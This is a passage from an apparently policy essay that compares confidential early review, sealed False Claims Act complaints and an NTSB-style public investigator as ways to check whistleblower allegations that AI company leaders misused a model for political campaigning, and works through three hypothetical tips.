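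The best safeguard is probably a second recipient who does not answer to the official, such as a judge. This person would receive the employee's statement, the questions and the report at the same time as the official, and could order more work. The employee could also have the right to take a rejected allegation to another authority after 30 days. Similarly, a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can continue a case alone if the government declines to join it, although the government can also ask the court to dismiss it over the whistleblower's objections.

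A second recipient makes a leak slightly more likely. Without one, though, the fourth premise fails whenever the official would prefer not to act.

### Late warnings

Secrecy can protect guilty leaders and keep a warning from people who need it. Two weeks of secrecy would often do little such harm, but confidential investigations can last much longer than planned.

In two lawsuits under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers accused the nursing home company HCR ManorCare and related companies of billing the government for care that was grossly substandard or never provided. A court kept one suit secret for more than nine years and the other for more than eight while the government investigated, so residents and their families could not read the allegations. The companies knew about the investigation by June 2021, when they were already handing over documents, so for almost four more years the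 secrecy mainly kept the public uninformed.

In April 2026, Judge Marston ordered the release of the government's requests for more time in *United States ex rel. Compton v. HCR ManorCare, Inc*, though the government could still ask for limited redactions (Marston, 2026). Marston wrote that the secrecy was meant to avoid alerting the defendants to the investigation, and that it did not protect the government's methods in general. The case is still open, and the allegations may be false. But if they are true, families chose nursing homes for years without information that might have changed their minds.

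An AI review should have a fixed end date, and the official should be free to warn people before it ends. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, can issue safety recommendations at any time during an investigation. The official could likewise warn people without naming the developer. If the official received a tip that a model was about to break into a state's voter database, they could ask the state to check its security that day.

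Preparation mostly determines whether a report can arrive in time. As of December 2026, no official has the necessary agreements in place, so the fifth premise is probably false for most allegations about an event only a few weeks away.

### The sealed complaint

The False Claims Act is also a possible alternative to early review, because the government starts to investigate before the company learns of the complaint. The whistleblower, who must have a lawyer, files the complaint with a federal court and sends the evidence to the government. The complaint stays secret, or under seal, for at least 60 days. By the end of that time, the government must take over the case, leave it to the whistleblower, or ask the judge for an extension. It must show "good cause" for an extension but can present its reasons in private.

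When Congress added the seal in 1986, a Senate report predicted that 60 days would be enough in the vast majority of cases. *False Claims Act Cases*, an undated Department of Justice memo about one federal district, says the government usually asks to extend the seal by six months at a time. Most of the cases the government joined or settled in that district stayed sealed for at least two years. The government joins fewer than a quarter of all cases. Older government figures cited by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press put the average seal at 13 months, but they include cases the government declined to join, in which the seal probably ended sooner.

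Long delays can also damage the government's own case. In May 2007, James Aldridge, a former hospital chief executive, accused the owners of a 25-bed hospital in Mississippi of defrauding Medicare. The government asked for 18 extensions and did not join the case until September 2015, more than eight years later. Medicare kept paying the hospital in the meantime. The government won a judgment of about $32 million, but an appeals court cut it by more than half because many of the claims were too old. In *United States ex rel. Aldridge v. Corporate Management, Incorporated* (Wilson, 2023), the appeals court called the delay "inexcusable" and criticized the trial judge for allowing it.

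Requiring a judge's approval did little to limit secrecy in these cases, partly because the judges heard no arguments against the extensions. A law on AI reviews could set a maximum period of secrecy that no judge can extend, or require that a lawyer be appointed to argue for ending the secrecy whenever an extension is requested.

A short seal would probably be lawful. In *ACLU v. Holder*, the challengers argued that the False Claims Act's seal provision violated the public's right to see court proceedings and silenced whistleblowers. The Fourth Circuit upheld the provision in March 2011, according to TZ Legal's *Court Upholds Constitutionality of “Under Seal” Provision of False Claims Act* (2011).

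The False Claims Act would not normally cover the employee's allegation, because a secret political campaign does not defraud the government of money. The government would also recover nothing to fund the whistleblower's reward, which is usually 15% to 30% of the recovery. But the Act's protection against retaliation would be worth copying. An employee fired for trying to stop fraud can get the job back with double the lost pay.

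The larger difficulty is that the developer holds the best evidence. In an ordinary fraud case, the government may already have the false bills, so it can learn a lot before it contacts the company. An official investigating an AI developer would need the developer's logs almost immediately, and asking for them would end the secrecy. The official would still need technical experts to read them.

### A public investigator modelled on the NTSB

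In a Guardian article on September 8, 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes much of their proposal. The body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only after a clear trigger and limit its inquiry to that incident. The law could also protect certain confidential information and give one agency priority over the others.

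Arnold and Llerena noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident needed the company's consent. In August, Arnold had called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use their models internally, according to LawAI (2026). The body Arnold and Llerena propose would be a clear improvement on voluntary reviews, especially when a company's leaders have something to hide.

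Arnold and Llerena's model is the NTSB, which can subpoena witnesses and evidence under the U.S. Code. It also asks companies to lend it technical experts, who report to the NTSB during the investigation. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that lawyers cannot take part. The companies check the factual reports for accuracy but do not help to analyse the evidence or write the final report. Another section of the U.S. Code bars the use of the NTSB's reports in civil lawsuits for damages, so engineers can worry less that helping the investigation will lose their employer a lawsuit.

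These rules would suit an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where everyone agrees that something went wrong, but they fit the employee's allegation poorly. A public investigation of a plane crash accuses nobody of anything new. The NTSB published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations after the midair collision near Washington in January 2025. But if an agency announced that it was investigating whether an AI company's chief executive was secretly running a political campaign, the announcement would do most of the damage of an accusation.

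According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency also leaves the lead to local police or the FBI if a disaster turns out to be a criminal act. In the employee's case, nobody would know at the start whether there had been a crime, a breach of company policy or an ordinary test.

The NTSB is also slow, aiming to finish investigations in 12 to 24 months, and it cannot force anyone to follow its advice. It had recommended equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them for about two decades, but the aviation regulator had not adopted the recommendation, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

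Congress could copy only part of this. It could let the new body open a case after a sworn statement with details that reviewers can check, and keep the first stage secret. If reviewers confirmed serious harm, the body could then investigate in public. Under this arrangement, the two designs would work together, with the public investigator appointing the confidential reviewers. However, the president would probably choose the body's leaders, so it would still need a safeguard against officials who wanted to protect an ally.

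| | Confidential early review | NTSB-style investigator | Sealed complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts it?** | A specific allegation | A serious incident | A whistleblower's lawsuit over fraud against the government |
| **When does the company find out?** | Shortly before reviewers arrive | Usually straight away | When the government asks it for evidence, or later |
| **How long does it take?** | About two weeks, if prepared in advance | 12 to 24 months for the NTSB | 60 days in theory, often years |
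| **What does the public learn?** | Usually nothing, unless officials act on the report | The evidence, the cause and any recommendations | The complaint, once the seal ends |
| **Main problem for the employee's allegation** | No law reliably provides for it | Publicity from the start | Covers only fraud against the government |

### Three test cases

An anonymous source writes to the official that the leaders of an AI developer are "using the model for politics", but names no person, date or model.

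The argument fails for a tip this vague. Outsiders cannot judge the claim, but reviewers would have little idea where to look either. They would have to search months of records from the whole company, an intrusion of the kind developers fear. If they found nothing, the official would learn very little, because the reviewers could easily have looked in the wrong place. The case for a low threshold for ordering a review rested on the assumption that reviewers would find the right answer, which is unrealistic here.

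The official should keep the message and try to get more details through an anonymous channel. If a second person who has never spoken to the first names a model and a date, the official can reconsider.

In a detailed tip with documents, the employee gives the official a photograph of a screen from August 20. It shows the model's codename, part of a fundraising email for a Senate candidate and the name of the account that requested the email.

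The argument for review before a public finding is strongest in this case. Reviewers could search the access logs for one account and one date within a day, and a fake photograph would probably have no matching entry. The result would matter because the photograph is consistent with both a real campaign and a test.

Clearer evidence of wrongdoing could make the review unnecessary. If the employee also had a message from the chief executive ordering the emails and asking staff to hide them from the company's lawyers, the official should probably take the file straight to prosecutors, who would need to check that the message was real but could do so themselves. Early review is therefore most useful when the documents are specific enough to check but leave room for an innocent explanation.

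On a Tuesday, the employee reports that the model will message two million voters on Friday, falsely telling them that their polling places have moved. The employee has seen a draft of the message and the name of the account that will send it.

A two-week review would finish far too late, so the official should first ask the company's independent directors to suspend that account and the accused leaders' access to the model until the weekend. Election officials could prepare a correction without knowing which company was involved. A suspension of a few days is worth ordering if the tip is more than 1% likely to be true, assuming the suspension does a hundredth as much harm as the false messages would. If the directors refused, the official would need a court order by Friday.

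Reviewers could still do the one-day check of the logs on Wednesday. If they found that the account did not exist, the official could lift the suspension early. The check would also help against people who invent an emergency to disrupt a rival, for example by getting its leaders locked out just before a product launch.

The full review would still be necessary after the weekend. If no messages went out on Friday, the official would not know whether the tip had been false or the suspension had worked.
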